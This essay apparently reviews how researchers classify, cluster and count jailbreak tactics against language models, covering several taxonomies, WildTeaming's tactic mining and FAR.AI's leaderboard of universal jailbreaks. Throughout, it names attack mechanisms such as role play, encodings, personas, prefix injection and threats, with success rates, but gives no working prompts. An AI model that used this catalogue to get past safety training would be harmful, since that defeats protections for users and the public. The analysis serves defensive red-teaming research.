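The taxonomies differ partly because the researchers had different aims. Rao and colleagues were describing language, and Zhou and colleagues wanted to help developers choose defences. Chu and colleagues hoped to steer researchers away from incremental work, and knowing a prompt's origin is useful for that. They found that attacks built from existing prompts tend to produce similar prompts, which a defence can learn to recognise. LAA, a heuristic search, succeeded 87% of the time on average without defences, but a single filter could reduce this to zero. PAIR and a related attack still succeeded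 more than 15% of the time with all eight tested defences in place.

But origin is a poor basis for counting tactics, because the same tactic could fall into three different categories. If someone copies a role-play prompt from a website, the attack is human-based. If a program mutates that prompt, the attack is heuristic-based, and if a fine-tuned model starts from it, the attack is fine-tuning-based. Chu and colleagues observe that two of the automated attacks they tested show trends similar to those of the human-written prompts those attacks start from.

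The schemes also differ in their level of detail, with one category in ATLAS, five for Rao and colleagues, six for Chu and colleagues, nine for Zhou and colleagues and 22 for Hong and colleagues. They are hard to translate into one another because the finer schemes do not simply subdivide the coarser ones. Zhou and colleagues put PAIR, GPTFuzzer and MasterKey in the same main group, implicit pattern, whereas Chu and colleagues put them in three different categories. Chu and colleagues put PAIR and GCG in the same category, but Zhou and colleagues put them in different main groups, so neither scheme is a finer version of the other.

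Some attacks fit several categories at once. Of the 43 methods in Zhou and colleagues' table, 31 exploit at least two of the four weaknesses, and two exploit all four. Chu and colleagues give each attack one category, so they file an attack called Combination under obfuscation, although it also dictates the opening and style of the answer. Its components belong to three of the five levels of language under Rao and colleagues' criteria. Hong and colleagues would give such an attack several labels, and they contrast this with another recent survey, which labels each attack only by its dominant mechanism.

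### The case for classifying by mechanism

Zhou and colleagues argue that most surveys describe how attackers build their prompts but say little about why the prompts work. Developers who know which weakness a prompt exploits may be able to block attacks that nobody has tried yet, as well as the prompts they have already seen. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest defences for each of the four weaknesses. For out-of-distribution attacks, developers could extend safety training to more languages and formats. For implicit patterns, they could train the model on adversarial examples of role play and appeals to authority. For attention dilution, they could divide long inputs into segments, and for prefix dependency, they could check answers during and after generation.

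Classifying attacks by weakness could also help identify duplicates. It is the closest equivalent to the root-cause test in software, and could show that two prompts with no wording in common rely on the same fault, or that two similar prompts rely on different ones.

It works only if the labels are correct, and for the most part nobody has measured the mechanisms they refer to. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for each weakness. For attention dilution it is

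$$D = \frac{|T(x)|}{|x|} \cdot \frac{A_{\text{distract}}}{A_{\text{harm}}}$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the original request, $|T(x)|$ is the length of the prompt after the attacker has rewritten it, and the two $A$ terms are the amounts of attention the model pays to the distracting and the harmful parts. (Attention, in this technical sense, is the weight a model gives to each piece of the text when it computes what comes next.) A request of 50 words in a prompt of 5,000 words has a first factor of 100, which anyone can calculate from the prompt. The second factor requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. Even with access, someone would have to decide how to combine the many separate sets of attention weights that a model computes.

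Zhou and colleagues labelled the 43 attacks without calculating $D$. All three independently compared each method with the definitions, then settled disagreements by discussion. This is a reasonable way to organise a literature, but the formulas make the result look more like measurement than it is. The researchers concede that some of the quantities cannot yet be measured directly, and that when an attack uses two mechanisms, there is no principled way to determine how much each contributes to its success.

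Labeling the encoding attacks seems to have involved considerable judgment. ArtPrompt, which draws words as pictures made of text characters, is labeled only as out-of-distribution, while CipherChat is labeled as both out-of-distribution and attention dilution. SelfCipher, from the same paper as CipherChat, is labeled only as attention dilution, even though Zhou and colleagues describe it as an encoding attack. Role-play attacks also get different labels. Persona Modulation, which assigns the model a character, gets an implicit-pattern label. DeepInception, which nests one fictional scene inside another, does not, though Hong and colleagues cite such nested scenes as an example of role-play exploitation.

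Zhou and colleagues tested their scheme on iMIST, an attack published after they had finished collecting papers. iMIST disguises harmful requests as calls to software tools and makes the answers more harmful over several turns. They could classify it, but they needed three of the four weaknesses. Since an attack may have any combination of these four broad labels, it would be surprising if a new one did not fit. They also note that iMIST's repeated queries were predictable from the scheme, because attacks that search for a suitable behaviour pattern tend to be iterative (a correlation of 0.57 across the 43 methods). This is a weak prediction, because searching usually means trying one thing after another.

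Hong and colleagues are more cautious, describing their vulnerability labels as weaknesses that an attack "plausibly targets" and warning that labels alone do not establish causality. For now, the same caution seems right for any taxonomy of mechanisms.

### Using a taxonomy to find duplicates

A company that receives a new jailbreak report cannot easily compare it with everything in its archive, but a taxonomy can narrow the search. If the archive were the 43 methods in Zhou and colleagues' table and the new report used an unusual encoding, a reviewer could start with the nine methods labelled out-of-distribution. Some labels are too common to help much. The implicit-pattern label, for example, applies to 34 of the 43 methods. 0DIN, a bounty programme for jailbreaks, uses a taxonomy with three levels, so a reviewer can search at different degrees of detail.

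Narrowing the search can also miss duplicates. If one employee files DrAttack under obfuscation and another later receives a copy and looks only under decomposition, the company will treat the copy as new. Giving each report every applicable label, as Hong and colleagues do, makes such a miss less likely but requires more comparisons.

The taxonomy helps a reviewer find the right category but does little to distinguish the attacks within it. CodeChameleon, CipherChat and FlipAttack have identical technical labels in Zhou and colleagues' table. The first presents an encoded request as a programming task, the second conducts the conversation in a cipher, and the third changes the order of the text. One could call them three tactics, or three variants of a single tactic that hides a request behind a decoding task. A finer taxonomy could give ciphers and reordering separate categories, but someone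 would still have to decide whether two different ciphers are the same tactic.

Zhou and colleagues excluded "minor variations without novel contributions" from their survey, so they had to decide which attacks were minor variations before classifying the rest. The survey still lists AdvPrompter twice, once with a single attempt per request and once with ten. The two entries have different labels because Zhou and colleagues treat the ten-attempt version as a kind of search.

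Performance doesn't settle how to divide the attacks either, because attacks in one category can perform very differently. Among the obfuscation attacks that Chu and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 16% for a standard encoding and 63% for DrAttack. In Hong and colleagues' tests on models available only through a public interface, attacks that transform the prompt had a 2.3-point advantage as a group, but a 1.7-point deficit without CodeChameleon.

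Even a single named attack can produce results that look like those of two different attacks. ABJAttack uses a helper model to write part of its prompt. Hong and colleagues ran it against Qwen3-8B with four different helpers, and its success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. It succeeded on 44 of 100 harmful requests with GPT-4o mini as the helper and on 42 with GPT-5.2, but only 18 requests were the same, about as many as would be expected by chance from two unrelated attacks with those success rates. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, and in some cases a helper refused to write its part. Still, a company that tested both versions on its own list of requests might conclude that it had received two different jailbreaks, although the method and every label were the same.

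## WildTeaming: removing duplicates by similarity of meaning

A reviewer can compare 43 published attacks by hand, but not tens of thousands of prompts. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first large attempt to have software decide which jailbreak tactics are the same. Its system, WildTeaming, collects tactics from real conversations, groups the duplicates and combines tactics into new attacks. The models, such as GPT-4 and Vicuna, are now old, so the success rates are of historical interest only. The method of finding duplicates does not depend on those models, and anyone using it today would face the same choices.

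### From chat logs to clusters

Jiang and colleagues started with LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations whose users had not been asked to attack anything. They took single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the answer, and sent the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model. They kept the 16,854 prompts that produced a harmful answer, presumably because even this model would refuse most plain requests. Gradual escalation could not appear among them, since it needs more than one turn.

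The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and wrote a seed list of 35 tactics, each with a short definition. The list already reflects decisions about which tactics count as the same. It has four separate entries for putting the request into a conversation, a play script or one of two data formats. Two other entries have different names but both mean giving the request a good moral reason. Another entry, asking for something rare, describes the request itself rather than a way of getting it past a guardrail.

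GPT-4 did the rest of the labelling. For each prompt, it first extracted the plain harmful request and then listed every tactic that the user had added to it. It was told to choose tactics from the seed list, and to propose and define a new one only if the list had nothing similar. But Jiang and colleagues describe no step that adds new tactics to the list, so GPT-4 could define the same new tactic slightly differently each time it appeared in a prompt.

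GPT-4 produced 105,438 labels, an average of 6.3 per prompt. To remove duplicates, the researchers turned each tactic's definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clustered the embeddings with a similarity threshold of 0.75. They used definitions because tactics with very different names could have the same definition. They call the resulting 5,688 clusters unique.

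The most common tactic was a fictitious scenario, at 15.5%, followed by giving the model a personality (8.8%), insisting on compliance (8.2%), supplying the beginning of the answer (8.0%) and adding irrelevant distractors (7.0%). The 15 most common tactics add up to 77.2%. Jiang and colleagues call these figures a "percentage of occurrence" without saying what they are percentages of. If they are shares of all labels, the 15 tactics cover more than three-quarters of the data, and the other 5,673 clusters have about four labels each. If they are shares of prompts, the 15 tactics cover only about 12% of the labels, because the average prompt has more than six. The first reading suggests that users mostly relied on a few familiar tactics, and the second suggests that they used a great variety.

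LMSYS-Chat-1M alone gave 2,526 clusters, WildChat alone gave 3,903, and the two combined gave 5,688. If the clusters were the same in all three counts, only 741 of them appeared in both logs. Users of the two services may have favoured different tactics, or many clusters may be rare wordings of common tactics that the software failed to match.

### Why the threshold does not settle the count

Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

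$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the two embeddings' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and what counts as a high score depends on the model that produced them.

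A threshold turns these scores into a yes-or-no answer for each pair, but a count needs groups, and the pairs may not fit together. Take three invented definitions with invented scores:

- A: the attacker places the request in a story.
- B: the attacker has the model play a fictional AI without rules.
- C: the attacker tells the model that its rules no longer apply.

Suppose that A and B score 0.78, B and C score 0.78, and A and C score only 0.60. At a threshold of 0.75, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. Matching by threshold is therefore not transitive, so the number of tactics depends on the clustering rule.

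| Clustering rule | Result at 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Link every close pair | One cluster: A, B and C |
| Require all members of a cluster to be close | Two clusters: B joins either A or C |
| Require the average similarity between merged groups to reach the threshold | Two clusters: B joins either A or C |
| Compare each new item with those already kept | One item if B comes first, otherwise two |

The second rule determines the number of tactics but not which definitions belong together, because B is equally close to both neighbours. The fourth gives different answers when the same three definitions come in a different order, which would be awkward for a company that receives reports one at a time. The threshold also matters, since all four rules give three tactics at 0.80 and one at 0.60.

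The similarity can be even lower than 0.60. If two definitions each have similarity $t$ to a third, their similarity to each other can be as low as $2t^2 - 1$ (for $t$ between 0 and 1). At $t = 0.75$ this is 0.125, so two definitions that both just match a third may have almost nothing in common. To guarantee that they match each other at 0.75, $t$ must be at least about 0.935. A rule that links every close pair can also form longer chains, in which the first and last members can be even less alike.

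Jiang and colleagues name their embedding model and threshold, but don't state the rule they used to group labels into clusters. They published their code, but a reader can't tell from the description alone whether the same labels should give 5,688 clusters, many fewer or many more.

Two studies of malware, where researchers also have to find near-duplicates, describe their deduplication in more detail. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) compares YARA rules, which security analysts write to detect malicious files. It used the average rule with a threshold of 65% similarity, tuned on a benchmark, and found 94,400 distinct YARA rules. Even the tuned threshold reached an F1 score of only 0.77. (F1 combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches found, and 1 is perfect.) *APT-ClaritySet* (2025) merged near-identical malware programs by linking close pairs,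 but with a threshold of 0.9999, calibrated on held-out pairs. Such a strict threshold makes it unlikely that a chain of linked pairs will join programs that differ substantially. It still removed 10,477 of 22,035 programs, because attackers often reuse a program with only small changes. A threshold that strict would be useless for descriptions of tactics, since two people hardly ever describe the same idea in nearly identical words.

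### Two opposite errors

Clustering by similarity can keep two wordings of the same tactic apart, or merge different tactics because their descriptions share vocabulary. Raising the similarity threshold reduces false merges but leaves more duplicates, so no threshold removes both errors. Both seem to be present even among the five example clusters listed in an appendix to the preprint of *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024).

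One of the five clusters is named for role play as a rule-breaking entity. Its definitions about playing such a role and inventing an AI without ethics belong together, but it also includes threatening the model's existence to make it comply. In the seven-family taxonomy discussed earlier, such threats are coercive persuasion, and they need no role play. Another cluster, about commanding harmful behaviour, contains one definition that stresses the complete lack of subtlety and another about generating harmful content in disguise. These are nearly opposites, but their definitions share words such as "model", "generate" and "harmful".

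The same cluster about commands also contains a definition about making the model adopt a role that encourages harmful behaviour, which would fit equally well in the role-play cluster. Coded language also seems to be split. It has its own entry in the seed list, among the 15 most common tactics, but a definition about disguising requests with coded language appears in an example cluster about euphemisms.

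Some definitions also mix the tactic with the request, which a count of tactics needs to keep separate. Many of the logged conversations were sexual, and several definitions in the euphemism cluster mention explicit sexual content. The seed list has separate entries for role play as a sexual character and role play as an evil chatbot. If the same tactic is used for two kinds of request, GPT-4 may include the kind of request in each definition, and the embeddings will then differ because of the subject.

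At this stage, the software compares only sentences written by GPT-4 or the researchers, not the users' prompts. Two very different prompts therefore match if GPT-4 describes them alike, and two similar prompts fail to match if it describes one as a game and the other as a story. One of the most common themes in the definitions is "surrogate modality", the researchers' own term for putting a request into another kind of text. Few users can have thought of their prompts that way, but the phrase is common because the researchers put it in the seed list and GPT-4 could reuse it. A different labelling model or seed list would probably give a different count from the same prompts.

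The labelling also affects what counts as a tactic. The seed list includes asking politely and asking for step-by-step instructions, so an ordinary request can easily be labelled as using a tactic. GPT-4 found 884 tactics, in 66 clusters, in 500 prompts sampled from HH-RLHF, a public safety dataset of the kind Jiang and colleagues criticise for not being adversarial enough.

Later researchers have added a language model to judge doubtful pairs. *Lean Refactor* (2026) collects strategies for improving computer-checked mathematical proofs. Like jailbreak tactics, these strategies can be described in many ways, and the paper warns that embedding similarity alone tends to underestimate how alike they are when they share an idea but use different terms or levels of detail. Its pipeline therefore uses embeddings to find the ten nearest entries for each new strategy, accepts very close matches at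 once and has a language model judge the others.

The judge still needs a definition of a duplicate. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026), which collected ways of processing images to test detectors of AI-generated pictures, told its judge to group two methods only if a programmer would end up writing essentially the same tool for both. The judge had to keep methods apart if they shared only a theme or if it was in doubt. This test works well for image processing, where each method becomes a piece of code. It is less clear what "the same tool" would mean for a prompt-writing tactic, which can produce thousands of different texts. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* measures the overlap between the building blocks of two jailbreaks instead of comparing their descriptions.

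### When a rough count is good enough

To get varied attacks for safety training, Jiang and colleagues gave a language model a plain harmful request and two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and asked it to rewrite the request using those tactics. Filters then removed prompts that no longer made the original request or had become harmless. This produced 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts for WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts with answers. The dataset also has plain harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

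The training worked well on the small models of the time. In a test set of jailbreaks that people had shared online, 49.7% succeeded against a version of Llama 2 trained on a standard set of instructions, compared with 14.0% against a version trained with all four kinds of WildJailbreak data. With only the plain requests, harmful and harmless, the figure was 43.7%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from exposure to the tactics. The harmless lookalikes also helped prevent needless refusals. Without any harmless examples from WildJailbreak, the model refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% with the full mixture.

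These experiments compare kinds of training data, not ways of removing duplicates, so they do not show how much the clustering helped. They do show why its errors need not matter much here. Splitting one tactic across two clusters may give the training data more examples of it than necessary, while merging two tactics may leave too few examples of one of them. In either case the model can still learn from the remaining examples, and nobody's payment depends on whether there are 5,688 tactics or 3,000.

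A reward programme has to judge each report individually. If it wrongly merges two tactics, a researcher who found something new gets nothing. If it wrongly separates two wordings of one tactic, the company pays twice, and it may have to keep paying as other people notice. Someone who wants a reward also has a reason to influence the clustering, which the users whose chats ended up in WildChat did not. If the company compares written descriptions, that person can reword an old tactic until its similarity to every earlier report falls below the threshold. A threshold that works on chat logs may therefore fail in a reward programme.

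Jiang and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.75 to measure how varied each method's attacks were, comparing the prompts themselves. Each method had 30 attempts per harmful request. They recorded how often it found one successful attack, two different ones, and so on up to five, and averaged the five rates. A method that always succeeds but never finds a second, different attack scores 20%. AutoDAN, a program that mutates prompts written by people, succeeded on 89.3% of requests against Vicuna by the usual measure but scored only 19.4% on the averaged measure. PAIR, the rewriting attack described earlier, scored 59.5%, and WildTeaming scored 88.1%.

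Counting tactics changes the ranking. AutoDAN's successful prompts were almost copies of each other, with an average similarity of about 0.97, but they contained 36 clusters of tactics, while PAIR's much more varied prompts contained 27. AutoDAN also used more tactics than PAIR on the other three models where both were run, probably because it starts from human-written prompts that already combine many tactics and changes them little. Neither the similarity of the prompts nor the number of tactics is enough on its own to show which method is more diverse.

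### Multiplying tactics by requests

Once tactics and requests are separate lists, anyone can make a very large dataset by combining them. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of the Jailbreak*, took 1,152 entries from WildJailbreak, most of them adversarial, and used a language model to extract the tactics again. This gave them 912 "strategy sets", each with several tactics. They also took harmful requests from a second collection, JailBreakV-28K, and had 125 left after removing duplicates. They then applied every set to every request:

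$$912 \times 125 = 114{,}000$$

This design is useful for comparing strategies, because every set meets the same requests. It is also how Hossain and colleagues rank the sets for different kinds of cyberattack. But the number of prompts says little about their diversity. One more request would add 912 prompts without adding a tactic, and one more set would add 125 prompts even if it only recombined tactics from the other sets. The 114,000 prompts come from 1,037 ingredients, the 912 sets plus the 125 requests. (Hossain and colleagues also give totals of 114,912 and 115,037 for the merged data.)

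The 912 sets don't imply 912 tactics either, because just 14 tactics can form 1,001 different sets of four. Hossain and colleagues report that two tactics, putting the request in a context and role play, dominate in every category of attack they analysed. Their sets come from prompts that Jiang and colleagues made by combining mined tactics at random, so many differences between sets may reflect only the random draws.

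Near-duplicates of this kind can also distort experiments. Hossain and colleagues used their own scoring method to select 24,220 prompts, then used 80% for training and split the rest between validation and testing. In a grid like theirs, a test prompt can share its request with some training prompts and its strategy set with others. Unless all prompts with the same request, or all prompts with the same strategy set, are kept in the same part of the split, a model can do well on the test by recombining requests and strategy sets from its training data.

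Reporting several counts would make such datasets easier to judge. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious add-ons for AI agents, distinguishes exact copies, texts that match after minor changes to spacing and line breaks, and texts with a similar structure. It keeps these categories separate instead of combining them into one notion of "same attack". Removing exact copies eliminated 852 entries, and adjusting spacing and line breaks produced only 23 more matches. Structural similarity is used for auditing and for splitting entries between training and testing. An equivalent report for *The Art of the Jailbreak* would give 114,000 combinations, 912 strategy sets and 125 requests, along with the number of distinct tactics and the rule used to count them.

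## FAR.AI's leaderboard: counting shared building blocks

WildTeaming had to infer tactics from finished prompts, so its count depended on how GPT-4 described each prompt. FAR.AI built its jailbreaks from a fixed list of parts, so it already knew what went into each one and could compare the parts directly. It did this for *AI Security Leaderboard*, its July 2026 test of how well leading models' guardrails resist common jailbreaks.

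### Primitives, composites and variants

FAR.AI calls a single technique a primitive and a combination of two or more primitives a composite. A composite specifies which primitives are present and how they fit together, but leaves open details that a prompt needs, such as the data format for a primitive that presents the request as structured data. Choosing those details produces a variant, which is what FAR.AI runs and scores. WildTeaming's seed list had separate entries for two data formats, but in FAR.AI's scheme, changing the format only produces another variant of the same composite.

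The list has 67 primitives, which play four roles.

| Role | Number | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can work alone | An unfinished technical document whose missing part is the request |
| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the attack without carrying the request | A persona, or a false claim of authority |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the content | A text encoding, or a picture of the text |
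| Follow-up | 6 | Continues after the model's first answer with a fixed message | A call for more detail |

These roles describe what a primitive contributes to an attack but not why it works, so they do not correspond to the seven families discussed earlier. Sorokoletova and colleagues put personas and stories that contain the request in the same family, but here a persona is an augmentation and such a story would be a core strategy.

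Most of the primitives come from published papers, public code and online forums. FAR.AI usually rewrote them because it expected companies to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. It assumed that a tactic's mechanism would still work with different wording.

A variant has one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up. If every combination were possible, the number of variants (ignoring differences in settings) would be

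$$23 \times 2^{21} \times 18 \times 7 \approx 6.1 \times 10^9$$

Each of the 21 augmentations is either present or absent, which gives the factor $2^{21}$, or about two million. The 18 is the 17 transforms plus the option of using none, and the 7 is the six follow-ups plus none. Some primitives can't be combined, and FAR.AI puts the number of valid variants at more than $10^8$. Nearly all of these come from the augmentations, since adding one more that was compatible with everything else would double the number of variants. So a hundred million variants can come from only 67 tactics, or fewer if some of the primitives are near-duplicates.

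### What FAR.AI ran and found

FAR.AI drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, then specified another 500. The red-teamer also had to cover the core strategies evenly, but could choose personas, encodings and follow-ups that tend to work in practice.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technical questions that stated no intent and half openly harmful. Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests against four models would have required more than two million attacks, so FAR.AI eliminated weak variants in smaller early stages.

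| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A variant that passed the last stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak for that model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI compares such a jailbreak to a reusable key because it works on most requests in a domain, not just one.

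| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The models complied because of the jailbreaks. FAR.AI also submitted each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

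The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two columns and reports "448 distinct universal jailbreaks" for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Distinct" here means that no two are the same variant. But the count depends on how many variants FAR.AI chose to run. With 10,000 random variants, it would probably have found around 630 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, even though the model would have been no weaker.

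The zeros need similar care. If none of 1,000 random variants works, the true share of working variants is probably below 0.3% (with 95% confidence), so there could still be up to 300,000 working variants in every hundred million.

### The redundancy correction

FAR.AI recognises the problem of duplicates in an appendix on the cost of finding a jailbreak. It imagines two models with ten working jailbreaks each. The first model's are all minor variations of one technique, while the second's are ten different approaches. FAR.AI considers the second model more exposed and uses a formula that counts the ten near-copies as fewer than ten.

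The calculation starts with the set of primitives in each candidate jailbreak. Strictly, the items in the set are pairs of a technique and a part, where the part is presumably the region of the input that the technique acts on. The same technique in the system prompt and in the user's message would then count as two items. FAR.AI next removes any item that every candidate has, including the candidates that failed, because it cannot help to tell them apart. If $P^*(u)$ and $P^*(v)$ are the remaining sets for candidates $u$ and $v$, their similarity is

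$$\rho_{uv} = \frac{|P^*(u) \cap P^*(v)|}{|P^*(u) \cup P^*(v)|}$$

This is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if they are identical.

Each candidate also gets a weight $w_v$, the estimated chance that it would pass both a quick screen and a longer confirmation test. With FAR.AI's default settings, a jailbreak that works on nearly all requests has a weight close to 1. One that works on exactly 75% has a weight of a little over a third, and one that works on half or fewer has none. The effective number of distinct successes is then

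$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_u \sum_v w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}$$

The formula is adapted from survey statistics, where it is known as Kish's effective sample size. The average of $N$ unrelated measurements, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2/N$. If the measurements are correlated and have different weights, the variance of their weighted average is

$$\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{\sum_u \sum_v w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}$$

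Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/N$ and solving for $N$ gives the formula above. For example, a survey of 100 people who influence each other's answers may be only as informative as a survey of 40 people who answer independently. FAR.AI replaces the correlation with the overlap between primitives. This assumes that two jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 are as redundant as two measurements with a correlation of 0.5. The convention is reasonable, but FAR.AI does not test it against how the jailbreaks behave.

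FAR.AI also calculates $N_{\text{eff}}^{\text{ind}}$, the effective number with every overlap between different candidates set to zero, to isolate the effect of near-copies. The redundancy factor is $N_{\text{eff}}^{\text{ind}}$ divided by $N_{\text{eff}}$. It is 1 when the successful jailbreaks share nothing and grows as they become more alike.

Take three successful jailbreaks with equal weights, made of the primitives {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {e, f}. No primitive is in all three, so none is removed. The first two share two of the four primitives that appear in either, so their overlap is 0.5, and neither shares anything with the third. The bottom of the fraction is 3 for the three jailbreaks compared with themselves, plus 0.5 twice for the similar pair:

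$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3^2}{3 + 2 \times 0.5} = \frac{9}{4} = 2.25$$

Without overlaps the effective number would be 3, so the redundancy factor is 3/2.25, or about 1.33.

The formula also applies to the three story-based reports discussed earlier. Suppose the story is one primitive, the encoded answer is another, and the company's archive is varied enough that the story is not removed. Reports A and B have the same primitives, so their overlap is 1. Report C has one extra primitive, so its overlap with each of the others is 0.5. The effective number is 9/7, or about 1.29. This seems a sensible summary of three similar reports, but a bounty programme would still have to decide whether to pay for C.

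### How the list and the pool affect the count

The answer depends on how finely someone has divided the techniques into primitives. Suppose a and b nearly always occur together, and the researchers decide that they are really one primitive, m. The first two jailbreaks become {m, c} and {m, d}. They now share one of three primitives, so their overlap falls to 1/3 and the effective number rises:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{3 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{27}{11} \approx 2.45$$

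The jailbreaks now look more distinct, although no prompt has changed. Merging primitives can also make jailbreaks look less distinct. If the researchers leave a and b as they are and merge c and d instead, the first two jailbreaks become identical and the effective number falls to 9/5, or 1.8. This could easily happen with encodings. Two jailbreaks that differ only in their cipher are near-copies if each cipher is a separate primitive, but exact copies if "encoding" is one primitive with a setting.

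The count also depends on which other jailbreaks are in the pool. Without {e, f}, both remaining candidates contain a and b, so FAR.AI's method removes these primitives. That leaves {c} and {d}, which have no overlap, so the effective number is 2. It would have been 4/3 if a and b had stayed. Removing an unrelated jailbreak therefore makes two similar ones look completely different. If all candidates in a pool have exactly the same primitives, the method removes every primitive and the overlap becomes 0/0. FAR.AI intends the effective number to be 1 in that case, but the formula needs an extra rule to produce that value.

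This effect should be small in a large, varied pool such as FAR.AI's. Its candidates cover 23 core strategies, so no core strategy can be in all of them, and an optional primitive is very unlikely to appear in all 1,000 random variants. A company would have more reason to worry if it had only a handful of reports, or if all its reports came from people using the same tool.

In a large pool, ordinary overlap between successful variants matters more. If $N$ equally weighted jailbreaks all have the same overlap $\rho$ with each other, the formula simplifies to

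$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

As $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$. With a hypothetical overlap of 0.2, it is 4.7 for 63 jailbreaks and 4.9 for 385, and adding more jailbreaks with that overlap could never raise it above 5. This stops anyone from inflating the count with more combinations of the same parts. But the limit also applies to 385 jailbreaks with quite different core strategies if they all use several of the same augmentations.

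The overlap measure counts all primitives equally, though they do not contribute equally to an attack. Two jailbreaks might work only because both use the same core strategy, but if each also has five augmentations that the other lacks, they share one of eleven primitives and their overlap is only 0.09. This is a concern for random variants, because FAR.AI found that some of their primitives made almost no difference to success or even reduced it. Weighting each primitive by its effect would help, but the weights, and therefore the number of distinct jailbreaks, would differ from model to model.

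### Jailbreak counts and dollar costs

FAR.AI doesn't apply the correction to its headline counts. The 63 and 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and the 18 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro are counts of variants. Its best-known cost figures, about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also uncorrected. FAR.AI calculated them by dividing the money it spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found.

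FAR.AI uses the redundancy factor only in a second set of costs, which it models in the appendix. The modelled attacker screens candidates in random order and stops at the first one confirmed as universal. The expected cost is roughly the cost of an attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed per candidate, the number of candidates the attacker has to try, and the redundancy factor. In the three-jailbreak example, the similarity between the first two would raise the cost by a third.

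That increase is hard to justify if we take the model literally. An attacker who draws at random from a fixed pool finds one of ten near-copies just as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks, because only the number of successes in the pool matters. The correction makes more sense for attackers who draw from other pools, which might not contain the idea behind all ten near-copies. It also makes sense for a developer, who may be able to stop all ten with one fix.

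The modelled costs are higher than the plain averages, with a median across the five domains of $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the domains can also change. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as the weakest domain for Grok 4.5, at $24 per jailbreak. In the model, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5. Near-copies may be part of the reason, but the model also gives less weight to borderline jailbreaks, and FAR.AI doesn't publish the redundancy factors separately.

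The "hundredfold gap" in the press release's title combines the two methods by comparing plain averages for the weaker models with a modelled lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Using modelled medians throughout, the gap is at least 87-fold for Grok 4.5 and 36-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is still large, and the models' ranking stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

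### More jailbreaks, but the same weak points

The expert's variants were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were also more likely to work in three or more domains. This could suggest that the expert found many weaknesses that random search missed.

FAR.AI checked this by comparing average success rates in each of the five domains for both models, which gave ten pairs of numbers. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.93 out of 1. Expert variants did even better where random variants did well. FAR.AI concludes that the expert was exploiting the same weak points more effectively.

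The expert relied on a small set of primitives that worked well and left out many that random search included. The five primitives that the expert favoured most strongly over random search all increased the success rate. Since the expert's jailbreaks reused the same primitives, 385 of them probably represent far fewer than 385 ideas. FAR.AI does not report an effective number for them.

The correlation is only indirect evidence about kinds of weakness. It shows that the two searches succeeded in the same domains, but two different tactics could both work best on questions about explosives. With only two models, some of the agreement may also be because Grok 4.5 was easier to break overall. A stronger test would compare which individual requests each jailbreak worked on, or check whether a fix for the random jailbreaks also stopped the expert ones.

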